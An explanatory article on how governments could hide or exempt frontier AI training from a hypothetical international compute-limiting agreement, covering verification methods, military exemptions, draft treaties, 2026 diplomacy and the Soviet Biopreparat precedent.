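# Covert government and military AI projects under an international AI agreement

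## What would a covert government AI project be?

A covert government AI project is AI development that a government hides from the other parties to an international agreement that forbids or limits it. As of early December 2026, no agreement limiting the most advanced ("frontier") AI is in force, so no state has yet had one to violate. The possibility still matters to anyone drafting an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that holds back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage, and so may refuse to hold back unless it can check on its rivals. The evidence about covert AI projects consists of estimates, tests of detection methods, draft treaties, and the history of states that cheated on older treaties, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program.

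Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree not to train any AI system with more than a fixed amount of computing, and each gives the other a list of its data centers. Inspectors visit every listed site, count the chips, read the activity logs and re-run samples of the work to check that the logs are accurate. They find no discrepancies. But State B has also put 10,000 AI chips in a converted factory that it never listed, and it is using them to train a model with well over the permitted amount of computing. State B is in breach of the agreement even though the inspectors made no mistakes.

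### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the computation needed to train or run a modern AI model. One chip is far too slow to train a frontier model, so developers use fast links to connect thousands of them into a cluster that can work on one task. In a training run, which often lasts months, the cluster repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Each chip processes part of the data and exchanges results with the others before the next step, so training speed depends on the links as well as the chips.

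Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Since chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100e. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips.

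With these units it is easy to work out what State B's factory can do. The total is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the running time, times the fraction of top speed that the cluster really achieves. If that fraction is 35%, then 10,000 H100e running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 × 0.35 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose A and B set their cap, or compute threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. The factory would pass it in about 33 days. This threshold is invented for the example, and actual draft treaties propose several different ones.

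Nobody can reliably inspect a model's inner workings and certify what it is capable of, and often its own developers cannot either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for checking computing power instead. First, frontier AI requires it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters are physically conspicuous. Third, governments can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Fourth, computing power is measurable. Fifth, few companies control it, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

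Some of these reasons are weaker when a government is trying to hide something. Large clusters are conspicuous when a company builds them openly, but a state with an intelligence service can try to conceal them. The concentration of chip-making is a stronger reason, because State B cannot easily conceal chips from the foreign firm that made them.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use a cap on training compute as a test case, but they acknowledge that the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk and that agreements may later have to cover the compute used to refine and run models. They also list algorithmic progress as a core difficulty. As methods improve, a developer needs fewer FLOP to reach the same capability, so a hidden cluster of a given size becomes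 more useful each year and a fixed cap allows more capable models. Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying that a run stayed below a threshold from showing that the threshold was the right one.

### Correctness and completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, assesses whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. State B's list is correct but incomplete. Every entry would pass any inspection, but the list omits the factory.

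More inspection of the listed sites would not help State A detect a hidden one. Suppose State B has 41 data centers, lists 40, and keeps those 40 in full compliance. Inspectors would get the same clean result if the forty-first did not exist. Because the result is equally likely with or without a hidden site, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an analyst in State A who thought before the inspections that there was a one-in-five chance of a hidden site should still think so afterwards. Strict inspection of the listed sites might even push B toward hiding a site, since it removes the easier option of cheating at a listed one.

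State A needs information from outside the list to learn anything about whether the list is complete. One source is chip accounting, which compares the chips known to have been made with those whose location or owner is known. If sales records show that B bought 500,000 H100e and inspectors can find only 490,000, A has a reason to ask about the other 10,000. Inspectors' counts at declared sites help A judge completeness in this case only because the sales records provide a total to compare them with.

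Researchers on AI verification divide the problem in much the same way. Baker and colleagues separate checking that declared uses of computing comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. They split undeclared uses into unreported work inside known data centers and work in hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. They propose six layers of checks, ranging from security features in the chips to whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, because they expect that to be more reliable than trying to spot secret buildings.

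### Three routes around an inspection

State B's converted factory is an undeclared facility, a site that the state was required to report but did not. This is the most straightforward way to run a covert project and the closest to the nuclear cases. B breaks the agreement as soon as it leaves the site off the list, before any training starts. If State A finds the building, it can act on that violation without proving what the chips were doing.

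State B might not need to hide a building, because governments could insist on a national security exemption, a clause that places military or intelligence activity outside an agreement's rules or outside its inspections. If the clause lifts the rules, B can train whatever it likes on its military machines without breaking the agreement, which covers much less than State A may have supposed. If the clause lifts only the inspections, the cap still applies to the military cluster, but B can exceed it where inspectors may not go. Either way, A may know exactly where the cluster is but has no right to inspect it.

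It is uncertain how hard governments would press for such clauses. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. They are discussing devices, not data centers, but armed forces that won't let foreigners examine a drone's software seem unlikely to let them into a military data center.

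The last route is to spread a project across small sites. Any workable agreement needs a reporting limit, or inspectors would have to visit every university machine room. Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months for a similar reason. Suppose A and B exempt sites with fewer than 2,000 H100e from reporting. B could then equip six sites with 1,700 H100e each, 10,200 in all, and train one model across them over long-distance links. None of the six would be an undeclared facility, because the rules never required B to report them. The joint training run would breach the agreement, but inspectors could not detect it from any one site alone.

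Scher and Thiergart describe groups of perhaps 5,000 chips that together carry out a large training run, and they conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. They also observe that developers would probably train in a few very large data centers if there were no restrictions, so the agreement itself would give a violator a reason to scatter its chips.

A state could combine these routes, and each needs a different remedy. Better searching helps against the undeclared factory. The military cluster has to be addressed through the wording of the exemption, because searching does nothing about it. Countering the small sites depends heavily on how low negotiators set the reporting limit and whether anyone can trace the chips.

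Misuse of a declared facility is a different problem, though it is easy to confuse with these. Here State B lists the data center, admits the inspectors and lies about what the chips are computing. The inspectors have a great advantage because they know how many chips there are and therefore how much computing the site could have done. A site with 10,000 H100e has 24 million chip-hours to account for over 100 days. If the operators can show what 95% of those hours were used for, 1.2 million remain, enough for about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the same 35% of top speed. That is well below the cap of 10^25, so the unexplained hours would not be enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting.

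Verifying how data centers are used is difficult in practice. Inspectors have to confirm the operators' records, for instance by re-running part of the work in a data center that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart think building one would be hard. Harack and colleagues still judge that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, using purpose-built monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data center. But monitoring hardware works only where someone has installed it, and State B's factory will have none.

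### Diplomacy in December 2026

Governments have discussed frontier AI with growing urgency in the second half of 2026, but they have not yet agreed on anything that a covert project would violate. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, but GDN Online reported that the meeting was not meant to produce a treaty. In September, US President Donald Trump convened leading AI executives, who signed an agreement concerned mainly with self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

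The same month, about twenty leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, issued a joint appeal (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Of the year's statements, this comes closest to proposing a regime that states could cheat on, though it asks them only to explore the idea.

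The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, early warning of serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the developers among them promise mechanisms to shut their models down. They set no cap on training and provide for no lists of data centers or international inspections. "Competent national authorities" oversee compliance with safety standards, so each government would supervise the developers in its own territory. That may work reasonably well for companies, but it gives rival governments no assurance about a project that the supervising government runs itself.

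The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signers, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. His formal request was more modest, calling on states to "begin discussions", according to the UN's own account, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The elements he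 listed include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, but not a limit on how much computing a state may use. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the work will fall to his successor.

A week later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The compact has no text yet, and its proposed independent checks concern how developers manage risk, with no mention of hidden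 or military computing.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The two countries hold most of the world's AI computing power, and neither is on the published lists of signers of the September appeal or the Paris Call.

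## Could a state openly keep its military computing outside the rules?

State B could avoid having to hide a factory by handing the chips to its army. Suppose its agreement with State A exempts any facility that serves national defence. B moves 10,000 H100e from a listed data center to a fenced building on an air base, tells A about the move and takes the chips off its list. A can watch the trucks arrive by satellite. On the base, the cluster can pass the cap of 10^25 FLOP as quickly as it could in the factory. B's list stays correct and complete because the rules don't require B to list anything on the air base.

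A cannot point to a violation, whether the clause exempts military computing from the rules or only from inspections. Governments have written both kinds of clause, in AI law and in nuclear agreements, and small differences in wording have determined how much each clause exempted.

### Exemptions in existing AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly by how risky its uses are, and it adds duties for developers of large general-purpose models. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any kind of organisation, including private contractors, but the word "exclusively" limits it. According to the Act's recitals, the law still covers a system that serves both the army and civilian customers, and a military system that is later used for police work.

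The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as the cap A and B chose. A company that sells such a model in Europe has to notify the European Commission and assess the dangers. A defence ministry that trained an identical model for its own use, and never put it on the market, would have no obligations to the Commission.

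The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States and Britain were among the first to sign. Article 3 lets each party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions. It excludes defence without any such condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

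The military exemptions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention are weaker evidence than they seem of what governments would demand in an arms-control agreement. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had little choice but to exempt it from the Act. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work, in nearly the same words as the convention. Neither constraint would apply to defence ministries negotiating a limit on dangerous AI. Officials would still find the clauses a convenient template, though, and neither law gives other governments a way to check whether an activity is actually military.

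### Submarines and paragraph 14

Nuclear safeguards also have a military exemption, with more demanding conditions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to build nuclear explosives, but it does not forbid them to run a submarine on a reactor. Paragraph 14 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153, from the early 1970s) applies when a state wants to take uranium out of inspection for such a purpose. The state must tell the agency what it plans, and confirm that it will not use the material in explosives and that the plan breaks no earlier promise to use the material only peacefully. The state and the agency then agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections lapse.

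While inspections are suspended, the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has a say over timing and reporting, but the text rules out any "approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

No state had completed such an arrangement when Australia and Brazil opened talks with the agency about theirs. Australia is to receive submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United States and Britain, and their reactors will run on weapons-grade uranium. The partners plan to deliver the reactors as sealed, welded units, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Brazil is developing its own reactor and plans to use much less enriched fuel. Its arrangement would fall under an equivalent clause in the safeguards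 agreement it shares with Argentina. Less trusted states can invoke the same paragraph, and in 2018 Iran told the agency that it intended to build naval reactors.

Part of paragraph 14 would work well for chips. The agency measures the uranium before it leaves inspection, so everyone knows how much is out of sight. If inspectors had counted B's 10,000 chips before the move to the air base, A would likewise know how many were there. But the physical obstacles to cheating would not carry over. To make a bomb from Australia's fuel, engineers would have to take a submarine out of service, cut open a sealed reactor and process the fuel chemically. A cluster that analyses satellite photographs can be switched to training a forbidden model with little more than new software.

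The United States has a much looser arrangement. Its Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens the agency's access, came into force in 2009. Washington may refuse access wherever it would expose "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or places and information associated with them, and it decides for itself what qualifies. Other states could accept this because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already permits the United States to have nuclear weapons. Inspectors there are not looking for a secret bomb program, so the other parties lose little when inspectors are refused access. An AI agreement that capped training in both the United States and China would be different, because the same exemption would let each government keep inspectors out of the places where a breach would matter most.

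Armed forces have accepted foreign inspectors without such a clause when the treaty's purpose was to control weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors monitored the US Army's destruction of its chemical weapons at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky.

### Military sites in a draft treaty and in Plan A

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of an AI treaty with no military exemption. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far smarter than humans as an extinction risk, so the draft's limits are strict. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and gives states 120 days to move every group of chips larger than 16 H100 equivalents into declared, monitored facilities.

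A technical body could authorise larger runs for work it considers safe. The draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, with no mention of defence. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a cluster, its owner must switch it off.

Article VII makes the concession to armed forces by allowing different checks at different sites. A sensitive facility might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. In their notes, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that some of their large computers are not used for AI, but conclude that the coalition would have to verify these sites anyway. They also worry that lighter checks for some owners could look unfair and weaken the agreement.

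Classified data would probably cause the hardest clash. Under the draft, any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the treaty's technical staff get supervised access to all the training data. Yet the Pentagon plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data inside secure government computing environments, according to ScatterAI's *Pentagon Plans to Open Classified Data Vaults to Commercial AI Trainers* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review. The draft would require the United States to open those files to an international body and would let a Chinese official block the work. Neither government seems likely to agree to that, whatever security rules the inspectors followed.

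The other detailed proposal is the scenario in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and make AI research public, which leaves little obvious room for classified training. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the two governments move their chips into licensed data centers that each may audit. The planners estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. As a worst case, they assume that a state has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. By their calculation, the hidden project would need more than a decade to give that state a decisive advantage.

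That calculation leaves little room for an exemption. If negotiators exempted 5% of all chips for military use, the unchecked stock would be more than three times the remainder the planners allow for, even if no one hid a single chip. A military would also have a particular reason to stay outside the rules. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, emphasizes that each government could destroy the other's computing but would lose its own by doing so. Few generals would put computers they need in wartime where the enemy has a prearranged way to destroy them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, lists the question of who inspects military-linked infrastructure among the bargaining problems that a shared fear of AI does not settle.

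### The computing that governments already have

A military exemption would cover a lot of hardware from the first day. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, has a supercomputer called El Capitan for classified physics simulations. It contains about 44,500 AMD processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at training precision. These processors can also train language models. At the 35% efficiency assumed for B's factory, a machine of that size would pass 10^25 FLOP in just over a week.

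Commercial cloud companies also run separate regions for American secret and top-secret work. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, spread over its classified regions and a less restricted one. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 1.3 gigawatts would power some 900,000 of them. That is about twenty times the size of El Capitan, though the plan covers several years of building and a large part of the capacity may do ordinary office computing.

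American policy is to build more military computing. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* has a chapter on high-security data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies. In January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI strategy with a classified annex, so outsiders cannot read the whole plan, let alone count the chips involved.

The US Army is also bringing commercial computing onto its bases. On 19 November 2026 it requested proposals to lease land at nine installations, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). The sites range from Fort Bragg in North Carolina to Sierra Army Depot in California. The leases would last 25 years, possibly longer, and proposals are due by 18 January 2027, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. The Army prefers power plants with commercial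 data centers beside them and will consider power plants alone, but it will reject any proposal for a data center alone, according to Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. One reason is that a developer must be able to power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*.

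These projects show that the effect of a military exemption depends on how it defines a military facility. If the exemption is based on location, a data center at Fort Bragg that rents chips to software companies would escape inspection. If it is based on ownership, a classified cloud region that belongs to Amazon would be open to inspection, which the US government would not accept. An exemption based on purpose, like the one in the EU's AI Act, avoids both results, but inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing, and if they could find that out, they would not need the exemption's definition.

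In China the line between state and commercial computing is harder to draw. The central government set a target of 105 exaFLOPS of AI computing by 2025 (one exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second) and steers new data centers toward regional hubs. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identifies 207 AI data centers with Chinese owners, 106 of them operating. The total, including announced projects, is more than 750 exaFLOPS, or roughly 750,000 H100e if the operators quoted speeds at training precision, which is uncertain.

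Strider, a commercial intelligence firm, and SCSP, a policy group that campaigns for American competitiveness, also found that at least 88 of 856 owners, suppliers and other participants in the build-out, about one in ten, had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. The category is broad and could include a company that supplies the army with something unrelated to AI. The figure does not support the two organisations' statement that the military is a "central beneficiary" of the build-out, but it does suggest that Chinese officials could present many ordinary data centers as military ones if an exemption gave them a reason to.

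Evidence about the Chinese military's purchases comes from its public tenders. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, drew on thousands of AI-related tenders from three years, including hundreds for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on radar and infrared signatures. Another unit asked for 10 million core-hours on somebody else's supercomputer. Other tenders were for DeepSeek-based systems for translation, drone control and cyberattack training.

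The amounts are tiny compared with a frontier cluster. Sixteen H100s would be exactly at the draft treaty's limit, and the treaty covers only larger groups. But published tenders are a poor guide to the total, because a military has good reason to buy its most sensitive equipment in other ways, and McFaul and Bresnick write that they cannot assess the scale. They also find that China's best models come from commercial laboratories and that the military buys and adapts them, which is more useful for designing a treaty.

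The most dramatic claim about Chinese military computing has the least evidence. The Chinese military is building a command complex of about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing, ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground construction. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, argues that the complex could hide an enormous data center for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking. He reasons that the official purpose already explains the guards, and that a nearby lake could supply cooling and disguise some of the heat.

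Webster, an energy and security analyst at the Atlantic Council, found no public evidence of large AI computing at the site in what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that a government running a covert program would conceal the evidence anyway. That makes the idea nearly impossible to test, since a search that finds nothing would not count against it. He has established only that the site has enough room for such computing. Under a broad exemption, other governments would know where the site is but could not inspect it to find out more.

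### Would states sign without an exemption?

The case for exempting military computing starts from the ability of the states with the most computing to stay out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that such states will join only if the agreement suits their security interests. Inspections could show a rival how far a country's military AI has advanced, which tasks it performs and perhaps where it fails. A register of clusters would also give an enemy a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that other states could more easily disable chips gathered in known places, but an army would see this as a reason to refuse. On this argument, a treaty covering all civilian computing in the United States and China would still be worth having if the alternative is no treaty.

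The argument against a military exemption is that it would encourage governments to move advanced AI work into the military. The strongest models now come from companies, partly because companies have the engineers and the money. If civilian laboratories could not train above the cap but military ones could, a government that wanted a stronger model would naturally train it in a military laboratory, and it could hire engineers whose civilian projects had become illegal. The other side would expect this and feel pressure to do the same, so both could end up racing inside the exemption with less outside scrutiny than before. Such a treaty might be worse than none, because it would move the most dangerous work from companies that publish something about their models to agencies that publish nothing.

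Both arguments have merit, but they concern different activities. The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to how a military uses AI, including its targets, data and plans. Secrecy is not much of a reason for a military to train enormous models of its own, and armed forces currently get by without doing so. Commanders would therefore lose little they have now under a ban on large military training runs, but a great deal under a ban on secret uses. The chemical weapons inspections at Pine Bluff and Blue Grass show that states sometimes accept inspectors on military land. The comparison is limited, however, because the Army had already decided to give up those weapons, and nobody expects it to give up AI.

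### Exempting uses but not training

The most promising compromise would let each party run AI for any military purpose without having to explain it, but the cap on training would bind armed forces like everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly distinguishes a reactor that powers a submarine from a bomb.

Inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one without learning what the model is for. They could do this by checking the links between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth than ordinary use, so Scher and colleagues suggest slow networking cables that allow ordinary use but not training. They count servers as a single cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. A standard server with eight H100s has network connections of about 3,200 gigabits per second, so a limit of 25 would leave it with less than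 1% of its normal bandwidth. An inspector could examine and seal the cables without seeing any files.

The method has weak points. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt tasks many times and training them on the successful attempts. Much of that work is just running the model, which can be done over slow connections. Researchers are also looking for ways to train over poor connections, which is why the draft treaty would restrict their work. A military could also use its exempt chips to run existing models as AI researchers. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models of the time were not obviously good enough at this to matter. That judgment has quickly become outdated, as they expected, since they warned that monitoring would get harder the longer capabilities advanced.

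Classified fine-tuning needs some allowance of its own. The draft treaty permits up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that predate the agreement. That is about a fortieth of the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025, and is probably enough to teach a model military vocabulary or the features of a radar image. If negotiators let armed forces use that allowance without disclosing the data, and required checks only on the amount of computing, they would remove the worst conflict with the Pentagon's plans. The risk is that a better training method could get more out of the same 10^23 FLOP.

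### Capping the exempt chips

Negotiators could instead give each state a fixed number of uninspected chips. Plan A has a similar allowance for privacy. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, no more than 100,000 H100e worldwide could run AI for consumers without keeping records of users' queries, and only comparatively weak models could run on those chips. A military allowance like this would be simple to write into a treaty.

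The numbers are discouraging for anyone trying to enforce a cap on training. The table assumes the same 35% efficiency as before and that the state uses the whole allowance for one forbidden run.

| Exempt chips (H100e) | Time to pass 10^25 FLOP | Most they could perform in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 months | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 33 days | 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 44,000 (about the size of El Capitan) | 8 days | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
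| 100,000 | 3 days | 1 × 10^27 FLOP |

To keep a year's work below 10^25 FLOP, the allowance would have to be about 900 H100e, a fiftieth of the computing power of a machine the United States already has, and no nuclear power would agree to a limit that low.

A larger allowance would still have some value, because State A could plan for an opponent with at most 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year instead of an unknown amount. But the same amount of computing would support more capable AI over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the parties would have to cut the allowance by two-thirds every year to keep the danger constant, and a defence ministry's permitted computing would shrink from 44,000 H100e to under 5,000 in two years.

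### Checks that reveal only totals

Any allowance requires someone to confirm the number of chips, which inspectors could do by reporting only totals. Paragraph 14 works this way on paper, since the agency learns the quantity and composition of the exempt uranium but no military secrets. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 offers a practical model. For thirteen years, American and Soviet inspectors kept watch outside each other's former missile plants. Scher and colleagues recount that the inspectors could weigh departing vehicles and scan some of them but could not enter the plants. Inspectors at the gate of a military data center could likewise count the chips going in and out.

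In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA scientists built prototype instruments that measured classified plutonium behind a barrier and showed the inspector only whether it met agreed conditions, such as exceeding a certain mass. The governments never put the system into use. A similar device in a data center might report only whether the site's chips had done less than a set amount of training, or whether its links had stayed slow.

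Counting chips and metering their power would catch less on its own. Suppose inspectors know that State B's air base has 20,000 H100e and that the building has drawn close to full power for three months. They can work out that the chips could have performed about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, but a forbidden run and three months of weather forecasting would look much the same on a power meter. Frequent power readings might reveal when B was preparing for war, so B would insist on monthly or yearly figures. Totals can therefore confirm that a state is keeping to its computing allowance, but they cannot enforce a cap on training. They would work much better combined with sealed slow links, which limit what the counted chips can do together.

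Rival armies would not yet trust the tools for verifying AI workloads. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools were good enough for the data centers to restart. A cloud company might accept that interruption in exchange for compensation, but an army that has built AI into its command systems would be much less likely to. Military clusters are therefore the ones most likely to keep running without checks in the first years of an agreement.

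## How did the Soviet Union run a secret weapons program inside a treaty?

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, and the ban covers both armed forces and civilian agencies. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. For the next seventeen years, Soviet and then Russian scientists worked on weapons it prohibited.

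The Biological Weapons Convention gave members no right to inspect one another. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the British draft provided for inspections and banned research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Article I also allows germs of types and in quantities that protective or peaceful work can justify, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. A government could therefore hide a weapons program among its vaccine factories.

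### Why Moscow expanded the program

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the program had stalled. Most generals thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics until 1964 in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theories. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the later program, recalled that the military command had considered closing the stalled program.

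*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits two men with reviving the program. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He knew that Western laboratories were learning to move genes between organisms, and he wanted money for Soviet biology to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party leadership that the new techniques were vital for biological weapons. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the army's biological directorate and wanted to save its program.

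A top secret 1971 edict gave high priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. So the Soviet Union decided to expand its program before it signed the convention, and the decision came partly from scientists who cared little about weapons. Several former colleagues told Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who wrote the standard history of the program, that Ovchinnikov saw the work mainly as a source of funds and influence.

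Many of the people involved also believed that the United States was cheating. President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in November 1969, and the army destroyed its stocks in front of reporters. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Every Soviet weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB, the security service, claimed that the American program was continuing. They were usually told that the United States had moved the work to universities and private companies, which a tour of the old army buildings could not have disproved.

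The FBI and the US Army had encouraged the suspicion by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that a secret offensive program had survived. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. It is unclear how much damage they did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since false reports might have increased the amount of anthrax the Soviet army wanted without affecting Moscow's decision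 to cheat.

Soviet planners also had military reasons. They judged the United States to be ahead in nuclear arms, and contagious diseases might kill many of the Americans who survived a nuclear exchange. Many of the scientists named China as the likely target because of its large population. Zilinskas adds that leaders thought they had a good chance of keeping the program secret. This account is partly reconstruction, because the papers that record the decision remain classified and the scientists who have talked were not cleared to read them.

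### A real industry as cover

Biopreparat, founded in 1973, was officially a civilian organisation that developed medicines and vaccines. It secretly reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which ran the weapons program. One branch, code-named Ferment, dealt with human diseases, and another, Ekology, dealt with diseases of livestock and crops.

Much of the cover story was true. According to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Biopreparat*, about half the staff developed weapons while the rest worked on cures and antidotes. The Soviet Union also had a large legitimate industry that grew microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein. This industry needed the same tanks, filters and trained microbiologists as a weapons plant, so a foreign analyst who noticed a new factory full of fermenters could plausibly take it for a civilian one.

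The Academy of Sciences gave the program respectability as well as expertise. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute has said that five Academy institutes took part in what he calls a biosecurity program, under government decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985.

Former employees have described two cover stories, which they called legends, used inside the organisation. Officials told junior staff that they were doing civilian research, and told those who noticed too much that the work was a defence against foreign germ weapons. Learning the real purpose required a special clearance, known as F. The program was more secret than the nuclear one, because the convention had made it illegal. Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the army planned to use the weapons. Between 1990 and 1993 American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners about military strategy, and the two volumes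 they published do not contain the word "biological".

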